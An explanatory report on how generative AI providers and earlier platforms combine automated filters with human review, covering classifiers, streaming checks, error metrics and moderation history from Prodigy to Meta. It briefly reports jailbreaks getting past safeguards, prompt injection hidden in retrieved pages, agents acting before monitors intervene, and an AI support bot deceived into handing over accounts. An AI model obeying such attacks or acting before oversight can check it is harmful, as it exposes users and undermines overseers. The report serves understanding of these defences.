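# Combining automated filters and human review to control generative AI output

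## Where generated output can be checked and how a check is measured

Chatbots and image generators produce new text or pictures in response to a user's request, called a prompt. Users sometimes request content that the law or the rules of the provider (the company that offers the model) forbid, and some harmless requests get harmful answers. The provider therefore runs filters, which are automatic checks that can allow, block or flag a prompt or an output. A flag marks an item for further action, which in some cases includes review by a person. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, pointed out that people had argued for more than a decade about such systems on social media, where the content came mostly from humans.

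The simplest filter is a word list, which triggers when a text contains a listed word, name or phrase. The image generator Midjourney for a time returned no picture for prompts containing certain anatomical terms, such as "cervix". A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text or image is to break a rule, and the provider sets a threshold, the score that triggers an action. Some classifiers grade severity instead. In Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default threshold is "medium" on a four-step scale for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. An instruction-level override is an instruction in the model's context (the text it works from) that replaces a default behaviour. For example, a medical publisher might instruct a model to discuss drug doses without the usual warnings. A reviewer is a person who judges flagged items.

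### Trained behaviour and added checks

Much of the control is built into the model during training, when the provider rewards some answers and penalises others until the model declines certain requests without a filter. The *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls this training "safety-by-design" and the checks around the finished model "safety by operation". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the developer's software receives a stop code and, usually, the category of rule involved, so it can count these interventions automatically. A refusal that the model wrote itself arrives as ordinary text, like any other answer.

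Training allows finer control because a trained model can answer half of a question or point to a helpline. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine so that Claude would discuss self-harm with care instead of refusing. But some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round trained refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in the company's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone. That fell to 4.4% with its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which were trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse harmless questions slightly more often.

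An additional layer helps to the extent that it catches what the other layers miss. If trained refusals and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same requests, the classifier adds nothing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biological weapons separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

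Even so, the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6 with the safeguards on, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. GPT-5.6's successor did better against other testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. Astra also makes training harder to separate from added checks, because OpenAI trained into it a stricter refusal boundary that the company switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk.

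### From the prompt to the account

A user might ask a chatbot to look up a bank's recent customer notices and write an e-mail in the same style. The user may be a marketing employee at the bank, a trainer who teaches staff to recognise fraud, or a fraudster.

A filter on the prompt can use only the request and the earlier turns. It runs before the model generates any output, so it can stop a harmful request before anyone sees a response, but it adds to the user's wait. If it blocks the prompt, the user gets no answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that then returns an error code to the developer's software. Uploaded files can be checked by hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The bank request would pass, and should, because the marketing office and the fraudster could word it the same way.

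At this stage, a provider can change how the model responds instead of blocking the request. One way is to edit the system prompt, the text that the provider or developer places before the user's message to direct the model. When a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt that change the answer without refusing the request. A provider can also send the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent conversations with signs of acute distress to models better suited to them.

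The web search then brings in text that neither the user nor the provider wrote. A filter can block pages by web address alone, as Anthropic and its outside search provider do with illegal and rule-breaking material. A filter can also examine the retrieved text. For example, Microsoft offers a check for instructions that third parties have hidden in documents to misdirect the model. Either check has to finish before the model uses the page.

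The answer gives a filter far more information than the prompt does. An e-mail that asks customers to "confirm" their passwords looks like fraud even if the prompt was innocent. But chatbots stream their answers, displaying each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma: a provider can hold text back until a filter has checked it, which makes the user wait, or show it first and risk displaying something harmful.

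Microsoft offers both options. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, its service collects the answer in chunks and releases each chunk only after it passes the filter. Developers can instead send every token immediately while the filter checks the text after a delay. Microsoft then guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. By then a long paragraph may be on the screen, and the developer's software has to remove it. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

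In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a monitor judges the answer afresh at each new token and can stop it midway. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-by-token verdicts waver because half a sentence often has no settled meaning. Its filter waits for the end of each sentence and caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate (acceptable material flagged by mistake) of 7.41%. That rate would interrupt many acceptable answers on a service where nearly all users are harmless. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of live traffic, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because live traffic is mostly easy, unlike research benchmarks.

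Large providers now mostly avoid running a compute-heavy check on everything. OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. If they detect signs of upcoming harmful text, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. OpenAI reserves this for higher-risk uses. Anthropic screens all traffic with a similarly lightweight probe and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the first stage can flag more exchanges because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The stronger classifier also judges the answer together with its prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own.

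A filter can also fail to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the developer can tell only from an error note in the response. When the model works as an agent, operating software on the user's behalf, it may take a harmful action that can't be undone. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

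Once the answer is complete, there is less time pressure. The provider can search stored conversations for days or weeks and find patterns that no single exchange shows. Forty e-mails from the same user, each in the style of a different bank, are much stronger evidence of misuse than one such e-mail, which proves little. This is also the stage where human review is realistic. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Since June 2026, this rule has also applied to many business customers who had arranged for no storage at all. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, for instance after an automatic flag, and a log records each access.

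Customers object to having their interactions stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's solution is to let businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage, while its automated monitoring sends flags to the customer's own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* identifies much the same problem. Its existing checks for customers without storage judge each interaction separately, so a new system looks for patterns across related ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible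 child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

The last point of control is the account. OpenAI's developer documentation describes escalating measures for its GPT-5 models. The company may delay a suspect user's answers while it runs extra checks. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning e-mail, and OpenAI cuts off its access if the requests continue after a set period, usually seven days. A suspension blocks all future requests, including legitimate ones, and OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for attack and defence.

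### One model behind different interfaces

Most people use a model through the provider's own app, while other companies build the same model into their products through a developer interface (API), and the checks can differ between the two. Anthropic describes its hash matching of uploaded images as a feature of its "first-party products". OpenAI's monitor for agents covers ChatGPT and one of the company's APIs, but not the older Chat Completions API. When requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause anything.

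A provider also knows less about who uses its model through an API. Its contract is with the developer, whose thousands of users may reach it as one stream of traffic. OpenAI therefore gives developers the option, and asks them, to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can block one person without blocking the whole organisation. Anthropic advises developers to add their own precautions, such as limiting users to a fixed set of prompts or suspending repeat offenders. Testing a model through an API therefore does not test the app, and results from one developer's product may not hold for another's.

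### Counting a filter's mistakes

Take 1,000 conversations, of which 20 break a rule, and a filter that flags 40. The figures are invented.

| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 (false positives) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 items, 20 of which break a rule, and flags 40 items, 16 of which break it. The base rate, the share of all items that break the rule, is 2%. The 24 acceptable items that the filter flags are false positives, and the 4 violating items that it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, 16 of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, 24 of 980, or about 2.4%. Accuracy is nearly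 useless for judging this filter, because the filter is right in 97.2% of cases and one that never flagged anything would be right in 98%.

Real base rates are often far lower than 2%, and precision falls with them. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would break its harassment rule. If the filter in the table kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 of those turns, it would flag about 7 violations and 2,450 acceptable turns, a precision of roughly 0.3%. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would flag about 50 acceptable turns, and precision would rise to 12%. Most flags from even a very good filter for a rare offence are wrong, which matters a great deal if each flag suspends an account or takes up a reviewer's time.

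Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable material. Google warns developers that over-filtering can cause harm as well as make a product less useful. Whole systems show a similar tradeoff. SecureBio, an outside tester, tried biology requests on two OpenAI models with safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

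Recall is harder to establish because nobody has a list of the violations that a filter missed. Providers estimate it on test sets of known cases, which they often make difficult on purpose. On one such set, OpenAI measured the recall of GPT-5.6's biology monitor at 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that either check caught the case, a rough calculation shows that the two checks largely missed the same cases. Independent misses would have left about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5% of the cybersecurity cases undetected, but the monitor missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, the prompt check added less than one percentage point to what the answer check caught alone.

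## How social networks and marketplaces came to combine filters and reviewers

Online services combined automatic checks with human judgement decades before the first public chatbot. Prodigy, a subscription network owned by IBM and Sears, had at least two million members by the mid-1990s and marketed itself as a service for families. Members posted on public bulletin boards sorted by subject. A screening program checked every post for offensive language before it appeared. Board Leaders, contractors who enforced Prodigy's guidelines, could delete a post and send its author a ready-made explanation, such as "off topic" or "bad taste".

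Prodigy once reviewed every message by hand before it appeared, but it told a court that it had stopped doing so long before October 1994. By 1995 members were posting 60,000 messages a day, too many for staff to read. Because of volume, much larger services later moved towards a similar arrangement, in which software checks nearly everything and people look at a small part.

### Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy and Section 230

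In October 1994 an unidentified user of Money Talk, Prodigy's message board for investors, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud". Jordan Belfort ran the firm, which *The Wolf of Wall Street* later dramatised (Quartz, 2026). Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel.

Under American libel law, a newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement it prints as though the newspaper had written it. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the statement. In 1991 a federal court treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe like a bookshop, because CompuServe had little or no control over the publication at issue and no chance to review it before it went online.

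Justice Stuart Ain of the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court, treated Prodigy like a newspaper in an opinion that the newsletter Computer underground Digest (1995) reprinted in full. He reasoned that Prodigy had told the public it controlled what appeared on its boards, and that it exercised that control through the screening program and the Board Leaders. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day, but Ain held that incomplete control was still editorial control. The Board Leaders' contract stated that they were not Prodigy's agents, but Ain did not treat that wording as decisive, because Prodigy required them to enforce its guidelines and supervised how they did it.

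The ruling was narrower than later retellings often suggest. Ain decided whether Prodigy was a publisher and whether Money Talk's Board Leader was its agent, but did not decide whether the posts were libellous. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised, according to a headline in the Digital Media Law Project's record of the case. Still, the ruling discouraged filtering, because a service that filtered its boards risked a lawsuit over every libel it missed but could claim a bookshop's protection if it filtered nothing. Ain had considered the fear that networks would therefore give up control, and answered that customers who wanted a family service might pay enough to cover the extra risk.

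Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden offered an amendment in August 1995 that became Section 230 of the Communications Act the next year. In the conference report on the bill, negotiators from both chambers named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes (quoted in Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024). The section's first provision bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers objectionable.

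The courts soon read the first provision broadly. An unidentified user of America Online (AOL) had advertised T-shirts celebrating the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to telephone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, arguing that once AOL knew about such posts, it had a duty to remove them and screen for new ones. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. Most other appeals courts followed, although Brannon and Holmes see signs that some recent decisions read the provision more narrowly.

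American platforms could therefore filter as much or as little as they liked. (Whether the same protection covers text written by a company's own model is disputed.) But Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so a platform could still face legal trouble over images of child abuse, pirated films or counterfeit handbags. Companies built some of their most elaborate early systems to catch such material.

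### Reports, reviewers and rulebooks

The pressure to moderate most other content was commercial. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is a central part of what platforms offer, because people come to them for something more orderly than the open web. A site full of spam and abuse loses users, and advertisers avoid it.

The cheapest way to find bad posts among millions was to let users report them. In *What is a flag for?* (2016), Kate Crawford and Gillespie found the report button crude, because a flag records that somebody objected but little about why, and organised groups can use it against people they dislike. YouTube's figures give an idea of how noisy flags are. Users flagged more than 15.5 million videos between April and June 2020, according to the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. YouTube credited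 users with being first to detect only 382,499 of the videos it removed in that period, or about one for every 40 they flagged. The share of flagged videos that were removed was probably somewhat higher, since software may have detected some of them first.

At first, platforms gave the people who judged the reports little guidance. *The New Governors* (2018), for which the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed former moderation staff, describes how Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of instructions and were otherwise supposed to remove whatever made them feel bad. That approach works for a dozen colleagues in one office with similar tastes, but it leads to inconsistent decisions when hundreds of people in several countries judge the same kinds of photograph. Dave Willner, who later proposed moderating with language models, helped write the much longer internal rulebook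 that Facebook then adopted.

Klonick describes this as a move from standards to rules. Two sensible reviewers can disagree about what a standard such as "no offensive nudity" covers. If they instead have a rule that lists the body parts a photograph may not show, they can apply it in seconds and a supervisor can check their decisions. But such rules sometimes give absurd results. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and restored it only after an international outcry. More careful reviewers would not have helped, because the image broke the rule on child nudity as written.

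Large platforms also arranged their reviewers in tiers. In Klonick's account, the bottom tier made routine decisions, mostly in outsourced call centres in countries such as the Philippines and India. More experienced moderators supervised this tier and handled urgent or difficult cases. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters decided the hardest cases and revised the rules. Passing a case to a higher tier is known as escalation.

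The bottom tier was nearly invisible to the public for years. The information scholar Sarah T. Roberts called the work "commercial content moderation" and described it in *Behind the Screen* (2019), drawing partly on interviews with workers in Silicon Valley and the Philippines. Many were low-paid contractors who had signed confidentiality agreements and spent their shifts looking at violence and abuse. Roberts argued that their obscurity suited the companies because users could go on thinking of the platforms as neutral or automatic.

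### Fingerprints, then classifiers

A reviewer's verdict originally applied to a single upload, so if someone posted the same abusive image again, a reviewer had to look at it again. To address this, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which uses hashes to find copies of known child abuse images. Microsoft released it in 2009, Facebook adopted it in 2011, and other large services followed. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that each company could use the others' decisions to find the same files.

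YouTube had introduced a copyright matching system, later called Content ID, even earlier, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for a billion dollars over pirated clips. Rights owners supply reference copies of their films or music, and the software compares new uploads with them. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising revenue. Many owners choose the revenue, an option that doesn't exist when platforms remove abusive images.

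Content ID also shows how far automated enforcement can outgrow human review. By YouTube's count, it made more than 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes. The 60% figure cannot be applied to all claims, because people with a strong case are more likely to object. But an undisputed claim may still be wrong, since some uploaders may not know the law or care enough about an old video to argue.

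Neither system can recognise a newly written threat or a new video. To catch these, platforms used classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions. YouTube began using machine learning against violent extremism in 2017. It also hired more reviewers in the same period, and Google set a goal of having 10,000 people across the company working on problematic content in 2018. Better software had increased the need for reviewers because it found far more borderline material than users had reported.

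Facebook measured its progress by the share of removed posts that software had found before any user reported them. For hate speech, that share rose from about 24% at the end of 2017 to about 97% three years later. The figure is easy to mistake for recall, the share of all hateful posts that software finds. If a network carries 1,000 hateful posts, and it removes 97 that software finds and three more that users report, the company can truthfully announce a rate of 97% while 900 posts are still up.

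Before the pandemic, YouTube used machine learning to detect potentially harmful videos and sent many of them to human reviewers for a decision. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) reports that reviewers cleared millions of software-flagged videos every quarter. YouTube removed about six million videos in the first quarter of 2020. If "millions" means at least two million, at least a quarter of the flags that led to a decision were false positives. The reviewers made the system much more precise, and their decisions also served as new training data.

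### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020 the pandemic took most of those reviewers away from their desks. YouTube had to either reduce automatic detection to a volume the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove many videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. It chose the second option and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

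The table compares the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under the new arrangement, with the previous quarter and with a quarter two years later. The BBC and Tubefilter (2020) relayed the 2020 figures from YouTube's own reporting, and Google (2022) published the later ones. The last two rows are calculated from the other rows.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2022 |
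|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | about 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 | about 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 5 |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and successful appeals almost quadrupled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which would make the increase slightly larger. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Overall, there were 5.3 million more removals and 120,000 more reinstatements, or about 23 extra reinstatements per 1,000 extra removals, more than three times the first-quarter rate.

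The number of mistaken removals lies somewhere between 161,000 and 5.7 million. The lower figure is the number of videos reinstated. The higher figure comes from applying the 50% success rate of appeals to all 11.4 million removals, and it is surely too high, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and presumably picked the cases they thought they could win. YouTube had also stopped giving strikes, its formal penalties against an account, for most videos that no person had reviewed, which spared many creators an unfair penalty but gave them less reason to appeal. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many owners may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble.

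Several things changed at once, so the episode is not a clean natural experiment on what human reviewers contribute, though people often treat it as one. YouTube tightened its automatic rules for extremism and child safety in the same months, and lockdown may have changed what people uploaded. Some of the extra mistakes came from the stricter rules and would have occurred, at least at first, even with a full staff. But reviewers were normally supposed to catch such mistakes before a video came down, and in the second quarter YouTube corrected many of them only afterwards, for people who asked.

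The appeals figures also don't cover harmful videos that stayed up. YouTube intended to reduce their number by removing more videos, and it may well have done so. Even so, by September 2020 it was bringing reviewers back. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, explained to the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people. Nieman Lab (2020) quoted the newspaper as writing that "a significant proportion" of the removed videos had broken no rules.

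Facebook and Instagram had even fewer ways to find their mistakes, because they cut back appeals, which normally led to most restorations. According to the digital rights group EFF, Instagram users appealed about 8,100 of some 440,000 removals for alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020, and none of more than 380,000 in the second. The drop is not evidence that removals became more accurate, because users were told that the company might not consider their appeals.

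YouTube's removals have since climbed back, but its error figures have not returned to their 2020 levels. Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million removals for one later quarter, with 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstatements. That is again about five reinstatements per 1,000 removals, even though software first flagged 97% of the videos. In the second half of 2025, Google removed more than 20.7 million YouTube videos, an average of over ten million a quarter. The trouble in 2020 therefore more likely came from the combination of looser detection and missing review than from high volume or automatic detection alone.

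### How marketplaces screen listings and sellers

Social networks could see an insult in the post itself, but online marketplaces might not be able to tell from a photograph whether a silver bracelet was genuine. Marketplaces could also use evidence from the seller's payment account, sales history and ratings from past buyers. They had a strong legal reason to act because Section 230 does not protect them from trademark claims.

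At first eBay relied heavily on complaints about listings that had already appeared. In 1999 someone offered a human kidney, and the bidding passed five million dollars before the company took the listing down. Marketplaces developed long lists of prohibited and restricted goods, from firearms to human remains, and software that searched new listings for them. This works well when the goods themselves are the problem, but counterfeits are harder to detect this way because a seller of fake Tiffany jewellery uses the same words as a seller of the real thing.

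The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay in 2004 over counterfeit jewellery sold on its site. Tiffany had bought items listed there as Tiffany silver and judged about three-quarters of them counterfeit. The courts found flaws in how Tiffany had chosen its purchases, but accepted that a significant portion of the listed jewellery was fake. A federal appeals court decided the case, *Tiffany v. eBay*, in 2010, and its opinion described in unusual detail how eBay's controls worked.

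eBay received more than six million new listings a day. It spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety tools and had about 4,000 employees working in that area, including more than 200 who dealt only with infringement and 70 who dealt only with law enforcement. Staff originally searched listings by keyword, but by 2002 eBay had added a "fraud engine" that automatically applied rules and statistical models. It searched for sellers who openly admitted that their goods were fake, and also checked the seller's internet address, account history and feedback. eBay used about 90 keywords to separate genuine from counterfeit Tiffany goods. Employees still reviewed some listings by hand.

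Rights owners provided another layer of review. Under eBay's Verified Rights Owner programme, known as VeRO, a company that believed in good faith that a listing infringed its rights could send eBay a notice. eBay aimed to remove the listing within 24 hours, and completed 70% to 80% of removals within 12. It cancelled the bids, told the seller why and refunded its fees. By late 2006 it was also delaying some branded listings for six to twelve hours so that owners could inspect them before buyers saw them. Brand owners know their products far better than a marketplace's staff do, so their notices gave eBay expertise it could not easily have hired. The programme also shifted much of the cost to Tiffany, which had to keep monitoring the site.

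Penalties depended on the seller's record. A generally honest seller with one suspicious item received a warning and educational material. Repeat offenders usually lost their accounts under a "three strikes" rule, and someone who seemed to have joined only to sell fakes could lose an account immediately. YouTube similarly removes a channel after three strikes or a single case of severe abuse, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains. eBay suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers a year, tens of thousands of them on suspicion of infringement, because suspending a prolific counterfeiter stops hundreds of future listings.

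Tiffany argued that eBay knew many listings were fake and should have done more to prevent them. The appeals court held that general knowledge was not enough to make eBay liable for its sellers' trademark infringement. To be liable, a marketplace had to know, or deliberately avoid learning, which listings were infringing. eBay removed the listings Tiffany identified, and the court counted that in the company's favour. A court had earlier treated Prodigy's screening as proof that it was a publisher, but eBay's far larger system helped it win. The decision also left the main burden of finding fakes with the brands, because a notice was the clearest way to give a marketplace specific knowledge.

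Marketplaces now do more of their checking before a listing appears. Amazon checks the identity documents of prospective sellers and often talks to them by video. In its brand-protection report for 2023, Amazon said it had stopped more than 700,000 attempts by "bad actors" to open selling accounts before they listed anything, down from six million in 2020. It attributes the fall to deterrence. Since 2023 a US law, the INFORM Consumers Act, has also required marketplaces to collect and verify the identity and bank details of high-volume sellers.

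Amazon's report for 2024 says the company spent more than a billion dollars and employed thousands of people to protect customers and brands from counterfeits, fraud and other abuse. It also seized more than 15 million counterfeit products worldwide. Amazon reported that its automated controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. This figure is similar in kind to Facebook's 97% for hate speech. It excludes fakes that neither Amazon nor a brand noticed, and some of the suspected listings may have been legitimate.

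Valid infringement notices from brands fell by 35% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of products on sale grew. This is a better sign of progress because the notices come from outside Amazon's own filters. But Amazon now lets some brands remove listings directly, which could account for part of the drop.

### Fewer reviewers after 2025

Social networks spent most of the 2010s adding filters and reviewers. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had gone too far. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong.

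Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened several rules, including those on immigration and gender. It also changed how filters and reviewers worked together. Software would continue to search for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but Meta would generally act on less severe violations only after a user reported the post. It raised the confidence its classifiers needed to remove anything, and more often required several reviewers to agree. It began using language models for a second opinion on some cases.

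Each of these changes reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. On a network of Facebook's size, even these small shares amount to a very large number of views. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

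TikTok has moved towards automation too. In August 2025 it put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, planning to shift some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors. The company said automation already removed about 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. The Communication Workers Union, which represented some of the moderators, called the AI replacements immature and warned that users would be less safe. The 85% figure does not show whether automation can do the moderators' work safely, because obvious violations make up much of what any platform removes, and the cases that reach a person are harder than average.

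Meta went further in March 2026, when it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the replacements, which are built on large language models, only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It reported that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had found before. Meta said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages.

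If the result on sexual solicitation holds more widely, the new systems are better than the reviewers at both finding violations and leaving acceptable posts up, which changing a threshold cannot achieve. But Meta chose which results to publish and gave no sample sizes or underlying error rates. Scams and solicitation are also often easier to define than, for example, hateful jokes. Meta's explanation of why machines can do better is most convincing for account theft. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each look harmless to a reviewer, but software can detect the combination.

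By June the timetable looked much shorter, because the *Financial Times* reported that AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes the target as applying only to the workload for specific content formats.

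If the total number of tasks stayed the same, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% would cut the human portion by four-fifths. Staff numbers might fall by less, because the remaining cases would probably be the difficult ones and take longer each. Meta says people will still design and evaluate the systems and have a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

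Hutchinson noted that intruders had recently taken over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by deceiving Meta's AI support bot. The bot handled customer service and did not review content, so the incident is weak evidence about the quality of AI moderation. It does show the risk of letting an automated system act on accounts without an adequate check.

YouTube's experience in 2020 is an imperfect guide to what will happen at Meta, because YouTube lost its reviewers suddenly and used older classifiers, while Meta has had time to compare its new models with human reviewers before it hands over the work. There is still some reason for caution about that timetable. In a plan that went well beyond content review, Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, that the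 company cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents underdelivered.

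## Matching words, names and file fingerprints

Meta is handing more moderation decisions to language models, but the companies that offer such models still use two of the oldest moderation techniques, word lists and hash matching. Both compare new material with a stored list and ignore what the material means. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider blocking certain keywords and web addresses as one layer of protection against child abuse material, and a Chinese standard requires providers to keep a keyword library.

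### How a word list works

Suppose a company runs a cookery chatbot for children and doesn't want it to discuss alcoholic drinks. Its word list consists of "gin", "port", "rum" and "wine".

The filter first normalises the text, or converts it to a standard form. It changes capitals to lower case, so that "WINE" and "Wine" both become "wine", and replaces unusual versions of a character with the ordinary one. Some filters also strip word endings, so that "wines" matches too.

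Next, the filter searches for all the entries in a single reading of the message. Searching for each entry separately would take 10,000 readings for a list of 10,000 entries. The computer scientists Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method for searching in one reading in 1975. It merges the entries into a tree of letters, in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. The program reads the message one letter at a time and keeps track of its place in the tree. After "w" and "i", it is two letters away from "wine". If the next letter is "t", it rules out "wine" and jumps to the longest beginning of any entry that matches the letters it has just read, so it never has to reread a letter. The search time depends on the length of the message and the number of matches, and hardly at all on the length of the list.

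The filter then applies rules about what surrounds each match. A whole-word rule discards the "gin" in "ginger". An exception discards "wine" when "vinegar" follows it. A combination rule counts "port" only if "glass", "bottle" or "drink" appears in the same sentence. If any matches are left, the filter blocks the message, masks the word, flags the conversation or passes the text to a slower check.

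| Message | Match on letters alone | Match on whole words | Match after exceptions and combinations | About alcohol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I put ginger in a rhubarb crumble? | gin, rum | none | none | No |
| Is red wine vinegar good on salad? | wine | wine | none | No |
| Which port do I charge the tablet from? | port | port | none | No |
| Can I add a glass of port to the gravy? | port | port | port | Yes |
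| What do grown-ups toast with at midnight? | none | none | none | Yes |

The rules remove all three false positives but still miss the last message, because it contains no listed word. Adding "toast" to the list would catch that message, but it would also block many harmless questions about breakfast.

Searching a message for the entries on a word list takes a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, and the same text gives the same result until somebody edits the list. The filter can record which entry matched, so an employee who gets a complaint about a wrongly blocked message can find the faulty rule in minutes. Before adding an entry, the company can run it over last month's messages and count how many innocent ones it would have blocked. A classifier's score comes with no such explanation, and retraining can change the score.

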